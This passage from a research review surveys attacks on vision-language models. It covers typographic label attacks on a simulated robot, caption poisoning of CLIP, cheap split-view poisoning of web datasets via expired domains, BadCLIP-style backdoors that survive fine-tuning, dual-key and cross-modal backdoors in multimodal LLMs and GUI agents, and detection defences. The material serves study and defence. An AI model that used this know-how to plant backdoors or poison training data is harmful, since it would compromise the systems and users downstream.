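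All the LLaVA models use the same image encoder, so the 27-point gap between the 13-billion and 34-billion versions must come from the language model and the training that joined it to the encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models are more robust. That fits the largest LLaVA and Gemma models, but size clearly doesn't explain all the results. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters did not help LLaVA, Gemma got worse between 4 and 12 billion, and the 90-billion Llama did worse than the 34-billion LLaVA. The largest LLaVA also uses a language model from a different family. The closed models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current products.

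A more robust encoder did not solve the problem either. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that loses only 25 points of accuracy to handwritten words when tested alone, compared with 65 for the usual encoder. The new model still lost 44 points, about the same as the original LLaVA-1.5 (42), and was less accurate than the original even with the words covered up. The encoder's robustness may not have carried over because LLaVA uses the embeddings of the separate squares of the picture, which still contain information about the writing even when it barely affects the embedding of the whole picture. Hufe and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that Dyslexify would protect LLaVA.

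Longer prompts did help. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 1,570 pictures with questions about objects, colours, numbers and common sense, and a misleading word lowered its accuracy by 42 points on average. When the prompt told the model to describe the picture in detail, add anything it had missed, and answer without being influenced by any writing, the loss fell to 14 points. A warning alone seems to achieve little. Westerhoff and colleagues told models not to be fooled by typographic attacks, which made no clear difference. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, an instruction to ignore the writing reduced the loss by only 1.5 points when the prompt did not also ask for a description.

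By contrast, extended reasoning did not protect commercial models against M-Attack, the pixel attack described in an earlier section. This may be because a written word leaves the information about the object in place, so a description can still recover it, while M-Attack adds false visual features that the description would include.

Westerhoff and colleagues cite a finding by Kimura and colleagues that models with better text recognition were more susceptible to instructions printed in the image. A later section covers such attacks.

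### Attacking many pictures with different words

Putting the same word on hundreds of pictures may make an attack easier to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore studied a "multi-image setting", in which every picture in a set gets a different word. Using sets of 579 pictures and 579 words, they found that the best method was to give each picture the unused word whose CLIP embedding was closest to the picture's own. A picture of a dragonfly, for example, got the name of a type of butterfly. On CLIP, this method raised the success rate by 21% over random assignment.

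The words chosen with CLIP also worked on InstructBLIP, a multimodal LLM with a similar encoder. They lowered its accuracy in choosing between the object and the word from 63% to 39%, while randomly assigned words lowered it from 62% to 49%. Wang and colleagues report these results as attack success rates of 61% and 51%, but InstructBLIP chose wrongly for well over a third of the pictures before they added any words, so the attacks account for only 24 and 13 percentage points.

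Hufe and colleagues did not test Dyslexify against an adaptive attack, arguing that written words give an attacker no gradient to follow. But Wang and colleagues' method chose more effective words without gradients, and an attacker could search in a similar way for words, fonts or positions that still fool a defended model.

### A household robot

A wrong label can have physical consequences when a robot acts on it. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) describes a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. A sticker with the object's name was placed on a surface closer to the robot's starting point than the object. In 40 of 59 trials (68%), the robot picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker but in three cases a knife in front of it.

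The robot accepts something as its target when CLIP's similarity between the picture and the instruction reaches 0.28. Other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25 and real targets 0.28 to 0.30, so the threshold separates them. But a legible sticker with the target's name on it can score as high as the target, so a threshold high enough to exclude the sticker would also exclude the target. Once the robot accepts something, it records the location in a three-dimensional map and doesn't check it again. In several trials it detected the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds, and came back to pick it up. In the 19 trials where the attack failed, the sticker's score never reached the threshold because of the viewing angle or because something was in the way.

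These results show what can happen after a typographic error, but not how often real robots would make one. The robot's original object detector does not respond to written labels, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other systems that rely on it. The robot was also unreliable to begin with. It completed 10 of 1,199 tasks and failed only at the final placement in another 49, and the experiment used just these 59. The experiment involves no language model, and its simulator counts an object as grasped if the robot is close enough.

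Iranmanesh and Liu suggest three changes to the robot but did not test them. The robot could confirm a label from several angles before recording it, treat CLIP's label as less reliable wherever a text detector finds writing, or classify the object again just before grasping it. Classifying again might not have helped much in their experiment, because the sticker was still in view when the robot picked up the object. Checking from several angles has the same weakness if the sticker is legible from all of them. Using a text detector addresses the cause more directly, but many household objects, such as medicine bottles and food packets, have their correct names printed on them.

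## Poisoned image-caption data and backdoors in contrastive models

Training on ordinary web captions unintentionally taught CLIP to rely on words printed in images. An attacker who can add image-caption pairs to the training data can plant an association on purpose. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify only one chosen input, such as a particular photograph of the red bus. A backdoor works on any picture that contains the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which pictures the model will receive.

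### How false captions reach the image encoder

For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis pair the chosen picture $x'$ with many captions $c$ that fit the wrong label. For a backdoor, they use many different pictures $x_i$ and add the same patch $b$ to each:

$$P_{\text{targeted}}=\{(x',c): c\in C\}\qquad P_{\text{backdoor}}=\{(x_i\oplus b,\;c): c\in C\}$$

They build the caption set $C$ by searching the training data for captions that contain the label, such as "basketball". Some of these captions fit the label poorly, like one about a hoop with no net, but enough of them fit for the attack to work.

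An attacker who poisons a contrastive model such as CLIP cannot be sure that training will change the image encoder as intended. This difficulty does not arise with an ordinary classifier, where training can lower the loss on a mislabelled picture only by changing how the network processes that picture. CLIP has two encoders, so training can lower the loss on a false pair by moving either embedding towards the other. If the attacker pairs a photograph of a bus with the caption "a photo of a tram", training can move the picture towards the caption, as the attacker wants, or the caption towards the picture. In the second case, the image encoder may be as accurate as before.

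Varied captions make that outcome less likely. With fifty different sentences about trams, the text encoder would have to shift fifty embeddings, while one shift of the picture's embedding lowers the loss for all fifty pairs. Even then, the attacker controls only an embedding. Somebody else later writes the labels for zero-shot classification or trains a classifier on the embeddings, and the attack succeeds only if the picture is then misclassified.

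Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP from scratch on two sets of captioned web images, one with 3 million pairs and one with 15 million. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million produced the 40% success rate mentioned in the first section, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among ImageNet's thousand categories. Fifteen poisoned pairs among the 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Training on the smaller set took about 88,000 batches, and at most 90 of them contained a poisoned pair. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed them.

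The backdoor's trigger was a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about half a percent of the picture. This attack needed more poisoned pairs. With 300 among the 3 million, or 0.01%, it succeeded 50% of the time.

Each model can hold only one such test backdoor, and three poisoning rates with 32 models each took nearly 10,000 hours of GPU time. For further experiments they therefore used a cheaper measure, which compares the embeddings of pictures with and without the patch:

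$$z=\frac{\text{mean similarity with the patch}-\text{mean similarity without it}}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarities between ordinary pictures. (The published formula divides by the variance, but the reported scores are in standard deviations.) Two unrelated pictures typically had a similarity of about 0.1. With the patch on both, it rose to 0.78, a difference of five standard deviations. The encoder had come to treat the patch as the main thing in the picture.

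A patch of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect, but the attack began to work with a patch of 4 by 4. It never succeeded on a model with 1 million parameters, worked inconsistently at 5 million and worked every time at 30 million, perhaps because a very small model has no spare capacity to learn a rare pattern.

The best placement for the patch depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, the model learned the trigger only if it was always in the same corner. With more than 300, random placement was more effective, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a picture.

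### Poisoning through the captions

Carlini and Terzis's attack required the image encoder to learn the false association. An attack on image search can work through either the image encoder or the text encoder, because the search engine ranks pictures by comparing image and text embeddings. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an attacker can redirect a whole class of captions in this setting.

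In one attack, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on captioned photographs, 0.08% of which were false pairs (125 in total) that matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. Afterwards, an aeroplane appeared in the top five results for 86% of new sheep captions, compared with 9% of randomly chosen captions. Searches for other things were almost unaffected. On the MSCOCO dataset, after training with 1,420 false pairs that matched boat captions with pictures of dogs, a dog appeared in the top ten results for 52% of boat captions, up from 12%, but hardly ever in first place.

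They also froze one encoder at a time during fine-tuning. An aeroplane ranked first for 20% of the sheep captions when only the image encoder could change, 26% when only the text encoder could, and 28% when both could. So either encoder can learn the false association by itself, which confirms the difficulty Carlini and Terzis describe. On MSCOCO, too, changing only the text encoder put the attacker's target class first more often than changing only the image encoder, although changing only the image encoder raised the class as a whole further up the ranking.

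When Yang and colleagues tried attacks on all combinations of 20 classes, the attacks meant to retrieve pictures of people were the least successful. They noticed that many photographs in other classes also show people, so the training data contained far more correct image-caption pairs involving people than the labels suggested. Correct pairs seem to counteract false ones about the same subject.

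### Getting false pairs into a web dataset

CLIP's original training set had 400 million pairs. At that size, Carlini and Terzis would have needed to poison 400 pairs to target a single picture, at their rate of one in a million, and 40,000 pairs for their backdoor, at one in ten thousand. It was not obvious that an outsider could place that many in a dataset somebody else had compiled.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that poisoning such datasets would have been cheap. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, maintainers usually publish a list of captions and web addresses instead of the pictures themselves. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can choose which pictures later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues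 call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different pictures at the same address.

They estimated that control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (the 40,000 in the calculation above) would have cost $60 a year. LAION-400M is an open dataset about the same size as CLIP's. Datasets become more vulnerable with age, but new ones are not safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day of its release in August 2022, $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

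The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the older lists. The domains returned an error message instead of a picture. The researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack on LAION-400M or on the 3-million-pair dataset that Carlini and Terzis used, and found none.

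Someone who buys domains controls the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. The cheapest domains may have no captions about the attacker's subject, so Carlini and colleagues simulated a more selective attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target categories, they found 1,000 captions that mentioned it and belonged to purchasable domains, and replaced the corresponding pictures with one unrelated picture. The domains for all ten categories would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. They then trained a CLIP model on the data, and it misclassified six of the ten pictures as intended. In a second test, a CLIP-based filter for unsafe images wrongly flagged harmless pictures in nine cases out of ten. Each result comes from a single model, but one trained at full scale and without altered captions.

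After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file changes at all) for every picture. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to reject any picture whose hash doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely for those who use it.

However, the hash check also rejects pictures that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the smaller dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hash. A user who enforced the check would lose nearly two-thirds of the original data. LAION made the check optional, and three new web datasets were released without hashes even after the first version of the paper appeared. A hash also does not protect against false pairs that were already online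 when the maintainer compiled the list.

### Does the share or the number matter?

An attacker would need 40,000 poisoned pairs to match the 50% success rate on a dataset of 400 million pairs if a backdoor requires a fixed share of the data, or 300 if it requires a fixed number.

Carlini and Terzis tested this by keeping 300 poisoned pairs and varying the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The backdoor was equally strong throughout, although the poisoned share of the data fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, its strength was also stable up to a million pairs but fell at two and three million. They concluded that dataset size makes no difference as long as there are enough poisoned examples.

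A minimum share of poisoned pairs, somewhat under 0.01% of the data, would explain these results just as well as a minimum number would. The 300 pairs never made up less than 0.01% of the data, and the 75 pairs began to fail only after their share had fallen below that. Testing which explanation is right would require putting 300 pairs into a dataset several times larger, and the researchers considered training at that scale too expensive.

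The results for a single chosen picture point more towards the share:

| Experiment | Poisoned pairs | Training pairs | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 15 | 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 per picture | 400 million | 0.00025% | 60% |

If only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, 15 should have worked at least as well as 3, and 1,000 far better than either. The comparison is rough, because the datasets differ, the largest experiment used another image encoder and did not change the captions, and chance may explain part of the gap between 40% and 20%. Yang and colleagues also found no relation between dataset size and success when they shrank MSCOCO to a half and a quarter while keeping the share of poisoned pairs at 0.24%. But the same result could occur if the attack needed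 only a fixed number of poisoned pairs and even the smallest set contained enough.

For text-only language models, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, so the share needed fell more than fortyfold from the smallest training set to the largest. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

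This may not carry over to CLIP. Souly and colleagues enlarged the model along with the data, whereas Carlini and Terzis kept the model the same when they varied the data. Carlini and Terzis also found larger models easier to backdoor, so enlarging the model might offset the effect of enlarging the dataset.

The type of attack may also matter. Ordinary photographs almost never contain the attacker's checkerboard patch, so adding more clean data would do little to correct a backdoor. A false link between sheep and aeroplanes, however, competes with every correct caption about sheep, and a larger dataset contains more of those. If so, the success of a backdoor would depend mostly on the number of poisoned examples, while the success of a false association between common things would depend mostly on the poisoned share of the data. That would fit the trouble that Yang and colleagues had with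 pictures of people, but none of these experiments isolates the effect.

For someone training on web data, the answer matters less than it might seem, because even under the assumption less favourable to the attacker, the 40,000 pictures could have been bought for $60. Finding enough of them with suitable captions would have been harder than buying them.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Most people who use CLIP download a finished model, and many then fine-tune it on their own data. Fine-tuning can remove planted behaviour. In the sheep experiment, an aeroplane appeared in the first ten results for 94% of the captions, but for 3% after training on 50 batches of clean pairs. An attacker who publishes a poisoned model therefore has reason to look for a backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

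Two different attacks are named *BadCLIP*. The one by Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) targets prompt learning, in which a developer replaces the fixed words "a photo of a" with learned embeddings that suit a particular task. The attacker offers prompt learning as a service and supplies a small network that computes the prompt from each image, leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. A faint noise pattern added to the image also changes the prompt, so both the image and text embeddings move towards the attacker's category.

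The attack needs only 16 labelled pictures per category. The trigger worked on 99.5% of pictures from the categories used in training and on 99.0% of those from new categories. A version that used the same prompt for every picture worked on 95% of pictures from the training categories but on only 2% of those from new categories, so the backdoor generalises because the prompt changes with each picture. The backdoor is in an added component, so a user who discards the learned prompts gets the original CLIP back.

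The other attack, *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), changes the encoders and aims to survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean data normally erases a backdoor because the two require conflicting changes to the weights. If the target is "banana" and the trigger is an arbitrary patch, the poisoned model has to place a patch that looks nothing like a banana near banana captions, and later training on real bananas can undo this. *BadCLIP* instead optimises the patch so that the original model already places it close to both captions and photographs of the target. Planting the backdoor then requires only small changes to the weights, so clean fine-tuning has less to correct.

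Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, extend the method and give a mathematical argument for its persistence. One fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by at most

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\;\le\;-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},\,g_{\text{ft}}\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\|g_{\text{ft}}\|^2$$

Here $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{ft}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and of the clean fine-tuning loss, and $\kappa$ bounds the curvature of the backdoor's loss. If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, the first term is negative, and a small enough step does not weaken the backdoor. They prove that the gradients don't oppose each other when the embeddings of triggered pictures lie close enough to those of the target. The result covers small steps near the poisoned weights, so it does not guarantee that a backdoor survives long fine-tuning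 or a high learning rate.

In their main experiments, they fine-tuned a trained CLIP model on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned to make the model classify triggered pictures as bananas. They then tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP. A later section explains the last two. The table gives the share of triggered ImageNet pictures that the model classified as bananas. BadNets is an older attack with a fixed patch.

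| Attack | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP | After CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% |

The last row assumes an attacker who also controls the training. BadCLIP++ makes its poisoned captions less suspicious by inserting a phrase about bananas into the original caption instead of replacing it. This change alone cut the attack's success rate before any fine-tuning from 98.8% to 63.2%. A better trigger and a careful choice of captions raised it back to 98.9%, but after CleanCLIP it was only 81.1%, lower than for the older BadCLIP, whose captions are more conspicuous. The near-perfect figures in that row appeared only after the attackers added terms to the training loss that keep triggered pictures and their captions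 together. Someone who can only add pairs to a web dataset can't change the training loss, so the most persistent version mainly endangers people who download a model from an unknown source.

The paper's results contradict its summary, which gives an attack success rate above 99.9% under 19 defences. CleanerCLIP lowered the rate to 96.3%, and a training method called SafeCLIP to 0.4%. However, SafeCLIP also left the model with only 15% accuracy on clean pictures.

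Liang and colleagues also tested the attacks after keeping only the image encoder and training a new linear classifier on its embeddings. On ImageNet, BadNets succeeded 0.2% of the time, BadCLIP 76.0% and BadCLIP++ 87.4%. Carlini and Terzis had observed, but not explained, that a backdoor can fool zero-shot classification but fail against a linear classifier on the same embeddings. These results may explain why. The model probably learns where to embed a fixed patch from the banana captions, which the new classifier never uses, while the optimised triggers also resemble photographs of bananas. Multimodal LLMs such as LLaVA also keep only CLIP's image encoder.

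## Backdoors with a trigger in both image and text, and backdoors in multimodal LLMs

A visual question-answering model takes a picture and a question, so an attacker can split a backdoor's trigger between them. Walmer and colleagues call this a dual-key backdoor. In their main example, the model answers "wallet" whenever the picture has a small patch in the middle and the question begins with "consider". With only the patch or only the word, it should answer normally.

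Splitting the trigger between image and text makes accidental discovery unlikely. Suppose one picture in 10,000 contains something that resembles the patch, and one question in 1,000 begins with the trigger word. If the two are independent, they occur together once in ten million questions. But the attacker must control both inputs, so someone who can only put a picture on a web page could not use such a backdoor. Walmer and colleagues imagine an automatic agent that trades used cars, where a dishonest seller could supply both the photograph and the text.

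### Making the model learn both triggers

Without precautions, the model learns the word and ignores the patch, because the word is the same token in every poisoned example and predicts "wallet" perfectly by itself.

Walmer and colleagues therefore divide the poisoned data into three equal parts. The first has both triggers and the answer "wallet". The second has only the patch and the third only the word, and both keep the correct answers. A model that answers "wallet" whenever "consider" appears gets a third of the poisoned examples wrong, so training pushes it to use the patch as well.

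This helps only if information about the patch gets through the fixed object detector, which may discard a plain coloured square. The attacker can't retrain the detector, but can design a patch that it responds to strongly. Walmer and colleagues choose an object and an attribute, such as "flowers" and "purple", and look for the patch $p$ that gives

$$\min_p\;\sum_{b}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(\hat o_b,\,o)+0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat a_b,\,a)\Big]$$

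The sum runs over the boxes $b$ that the detector draws on a picture with the patch added. For each box, $\hat o_b$ and $\hat a_b$ are the detector's predictions for the object and attribute, and $o$ and $a$ are the attacker's choices. The cross-entropy CE is small when the detector gives the chosen label a high probability. Optimising the patch over 10,000 pictures was enough. Crops from photographs of real objects with the same labels worked poorly as patches, often worse than plain squares.

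### Why a dual-key backdoor needs three success rates

The table compares the best plain patch with the best optimised one when 1% of the training data is poisoned. The last row shows a hypothetical model that has learned only the trigger word.

| Backdoor | Both triggers | Word only | Patch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain magenta patch | 78.5% | 22.7% | under 0.3% |
| Optimised patch ("purple flowers") | 98.3% | 1.1% | under 0.3% |
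| Invented model that ignores the patch | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The invented model would look best on the first column alone, although its backdoor needs only the word. The word-only rate shows this, and the patch-only rate would show if a model had learned only the patch. These two rates also determine how well hidden the backdoor is. If one question in 1,000 begins with "consider", the magenta backdoor activates on about one in 4,400 ordinary questions, and the optimised one on about one in 91,000.

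The optimised patch also needs less poisoned data. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 91.1% of the time when both triggers were present and 1.3% of the time with the word alone. With the magenta patch, the rates were 66.7% and 45.1%, so that model relied mostly on the word.

Walmer and colleagues then trained TrojVQA, a collection of 840 models for research on defences, which covers four detectors and ten question-answering architectures. It contains 240 clean models, 240 with dual-key backdoors and 360 with single-trigger backdoors. In the single-trigger models, a word was a more reliable trigger than an image patch, succeeding 100% of the time compared with 89% for an optimised patch and 59% for a plain one. Dual-key backdoors with plain patches averaged 77%, more than plain patches alone, presumably because the word made up for patches that the detector failed to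 pick up.

Larger question-answering models learned the combination more precisely. With the same detector and optimised patches, the backdoor succeeded about 88% of the time in both the smallest and largest architectures when both triggers were present, but the word alone activated it 12.2% of the time in the smallest and 7.2% in the largest. The larger model's backdoor was therefore better hidden but no more reliable in this comparison, although Walmer and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable.

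### Free text in place of a fixed answer

A multimodal LLM writes free text, so a backdoor can have more varied effects than a single planted answer such as "wallet". The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tests five effects on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. When the trigger is present, the model may refuse every request, add the attacker's sentence to an otherwise normal answer, comply with harmful requests, call a car a banana, or describe the Mona Lisa regardless of what the picture shows.

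In the main tests, the attacker only adds examples to the data for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. The attacker adds about 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones. The developer then trains the language model and the connector as usual and leaves the image encoder frozen. The table gives success rates for three of the effects.

| Trigger | LLaVA: refusal | LLaVA: car as banana | LLaVA: Mona Lisa | Qwen: refusal | Qwen: car as banana | Qwen: Mona Lisa |
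|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100.0% | 73.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| Small noise patch | 0.0% | 17.1% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 19.9% | 3.0% |
| Cartoon blended over the whole picture | 97.3% | 70.2% | 93.8% | 64.3% | 36.3% | 72.2% |

At this poisoning rate, text triggers are clearly more effective than image triggers. The patch's effect is smaller than the 17.1% reported for it, because the same model called cars bananas 11.2% of the time without the patch. A trigger that covers the whole picture is almost as effective as a trigger word on LLaVA, but not on Qwen.

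Raising the poisoning rate to 5%, or about 1,000 examples, increased how often the patch made LLaVA refuse from zero to 99.3%. The encoder was still frozen, so unlike the old detectors, it must have passed on enough information about the patch for LLaVA to learn the trigger. The attack may have failed at 1% partly because the patch appeared in a different place in each picture, which also made backdoors in CLIP harder to plant with few poisoned examples.

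Image generators show a similar imbalance. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) reports that when an attacker trains a diffusion model with triggers in both text and image, the text trigger accounts for nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The paper suggests that this happens because text produces stronger and more consistent gradients during training and because the text and image embeddings are poorly aligned.

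### Dual-key backdoors in multimodal LLMs

*BackdoorVLM* also tests triggers split between image and text, first without and then with the single-trigger examples that Walmer and colleagues introduced. The table shows how often the models gave the planted refusal. The optimised patch comes from VL-Trojan, an attack designed for multimodal LLMs that makes the embeddings of triggered pictures cluster tightly. The patch alone caused no refusals in these tests.

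| Model and patch | Both triggers | Text only | Both, with single-trigger examples | Text only, with single-trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, noise patch | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA, optimised patch | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen, noise patch | 100.0% | 99.8% | 93.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen, optimised patch | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 5.8% |

Without single-trigger examples, both models behave almost exactly like the hypothetical model that ignores the patch. On LLaVA, adding these examples does not make the backdoor require both triggers when the patch is plain noise, but it usually does when the patch is optimised. Adding single-trigger examples and optimising the patch also worked on question-answering models in 2021. Optimisation may not explain all of the difference between the patches on LLaVA, because the optimised patch always sat in the same corner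 while the noise patch moved around, and the text triggers also differed.

The paper concludes that text still dominates even with single-trigger examples. The results support this for LLaVA with a noise patch, but much less for the optimised patches. In some other tests of VL-Trojan on LLaVA, the text trigger alone succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, against about 97% or more for both triggers. A version of Walmer and colleagues' attack, with the patch optimised on CLIP instead of a detector, made Qwen describe the Mona Lisa 95.7% of the time with both triggers and 3.1% with the word alone. On LLaVA, however, the rates were 55.5% and 43.4%.

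### A backdoor in the borrowed image encoder

Poisoned instruction data affects only models trained on it, but a backdoored image encoder can affect every multimodal LLM that uses it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack that makes an encoder represent any image containing the trigger as if it were a target image chosen by the attacker.

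The trigger is a single noise pattern $\Delta$ that works on any picture and changes no colour value by more than 8/255. Liu and Zhang first optimise it on the unmodified encoder $E^0$, so that triggered pictures already move towards the target. They then train a copy $E'$ on 5,000 unlabelled pictures, mainly with the loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big[\cos\big(E'(x+\Delta),\,E^0(x_{\text{target}})\big)+\lambda\cos\big(E'(x),\,E^0(x)\big)\Big]$$

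where $X$ is the set of pictures and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The first term plants the backdoor. The second keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to the originals, much as FARE does for a defensive purpose. It is why an unsuspecting developer can use the altered encoder in a finished system without noticing a difference. (A further term helps to hide the backdoor from detectors.)

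With this encoder, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned the main content of the target picture in 100% of its captions for triggered pictures from five datasets. Its scores on ordinary pictures fell by 1.4 points on average. A universal perturbation of the same size succeeded only 10 to 53% of the time on the unmodified encoder, so most of the effect comes from the backdoor. The attack also succeeded 98 to 99% of the time on MiniGPT-4, through that model's own type of encoder.

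If the target picture shows a cat on a rug, the model can give consistent answers to a series of questions about the cat, without the attacker specifying the wording. The backdoor also worked immediately in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which uses the same encoder, whereas a backdoor in the language model would have to be planted again.

Poisoning CLIP with false captions does not give this much control. Liu and Zhang tried the methods of Carlini and Terzis and of BadCLIP on two smaller CLIP encoders, and neither method raised the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target picture by more than about 0.03. They suggest that captions lose much of a picture's detail, while a multimodal LLM uses far more of the encoder's output than the short embedding that CLIP compares with captions. But the test only measures similarity to one particular picture, so a poisoned CLIP could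 still mislead a multimodal LLM in a less precise way.

### A backdoor in the connector

The connector is much smaller than the encoder or the language model, so it takes little compute to train and is easy to share. *ProjLens* (2026) tests whether poisoned training of LLaVA's connector alone can plant a backdoor. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, success rates for four effects ranged from 82% to 98%. The triggers included noise over the whole picture, a coloured patch and the style of an oil painting.

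A smaller patch, however, caused the planted refusal only 1.5% of the time. Plain patches also failed in older models, but the cause here is probably different, since *BackdoorVLM* made a small patch work with a frozen encoder when the language model was trained too. LLaVA's connector converts the embedding of each square separately, so it can't spread information from the few squares a small patch changes to the others. Noise over the whole picture changes every square.

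According to *ProjLens*, poisoned training shifts the embeddings of all pictures in nearly the same direction, towards the attacker's output, so the connector does not seem to contain a separate mechanism for the trigger. The size of the shift depends on the length of the incoming embedding, and the trigger changes that length. The embeddings of clean pictures therefore move part of the way too. The model's normalised probability of the refusal text on clean pictures rose from 13% to 51%, although it still answered them normally.

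### Planting a backdoor in one modality and using it in another

A system that accepts text only from trusted users may still be vulnerable to a text backdoor. In *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker starts with a multimodal LLM that has a text backdoor, then alters a picture to activate it. The language model receives words and square patches of the picture as one sequence of embeddings. If a patch has nearly the same embedding as the trigger word, the model may react as if the word were there.

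The search for such a picture needs gradients only through the encoder and connector, but its success varied between models. Within 500 steps, it found a working picture for all 100 photographs on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, 83 on a small InternVL model, 4 on a larger InternVL, and none on two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models. Each model had a particular combination of trigger and effect, so model size may not explain the differences.

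Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, plant a backdoor in a connector offered for download. To plant it, they use one example and 49 altered copies, all from one modality, and average their embeddings. To trigger it from another modality, they use PGD to alter an input so that its embedding moves towards that average. On PandaGPT, a backdoor planted with images produced the exact target sentence for 99.2% of altered audio clips, and one planted with audio did so for 74.5% of altered images. On ChatBridge, which has a different type of connector, the rates were 61% and 89% respectively.

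These are the best results within generous perturbation budgets, up to 32/255 for images. The high rates for text are less meaningful, because the researchers changed the text's embeddings directly and did not find words that produce them. Still, disabling audio input does not disable a backdoor planted with audio.

### Agents that act on what is on the screen

When a multimodal LLM operates a phone or computer, a backdoor can affect its actions. *VisualTrap* (2025) targets grounding, the step in which an agent converts a plan such as "press the save button" into a position on the screen. When the trigger is on the screen, the agent clicks on it instead of the intended target. The agent's written plan can still be correct, so checking only the plan would not reveal the attack. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average, and the backdoor still influenced the agent after fine-tuning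 on clean data.

In *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025), the trigger combines the user's goal with the state of the interaction, such as earlier steps or progress on the task. Like a dual-key backdoor, this backdoor activates only when several conditions hold at once. But these conditions can arise in normal use, so the user may activate it without anyone inserting a patch or a special word.

*AgentRAE* (2026) uses phone notification icons as triggers and links different icons to different actions. Simple poisoning failed to produce stable triggers because an icon takes up very little of a screenshot and the rest of the screen dominates the model's embeddings. The attack therefore trains the model to distinguish the icons in a separate stage before linking them to actions.

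## Detecting and removing backdoors

A defender usually does not know the trigger or the planted output, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. The choice of defence depends mostly on what the defender can access. A developer who holds the training data can look for poisoned pairs or change how the model learns from them. Someone with only the finished weights has to inspect the model, retrain it, or screen its inputs.

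### Finding poisoned pairs before training

Pictures that carry the same trigger are close together in a poisoned CLIP model's embedding space and far from everything else. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, use this to find poisoned pictures. They train a CLIP model on the untrusted data, then compare each picture's embedding with those of about a thousand others chosen at random. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, there is a 90% chance that none of the others carries the trigger, so a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are clean and far away. If they compared each picture with the whole dataset, the poisoned pictures would be one another's nearest neighbours and look less unusual.

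One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, is

$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

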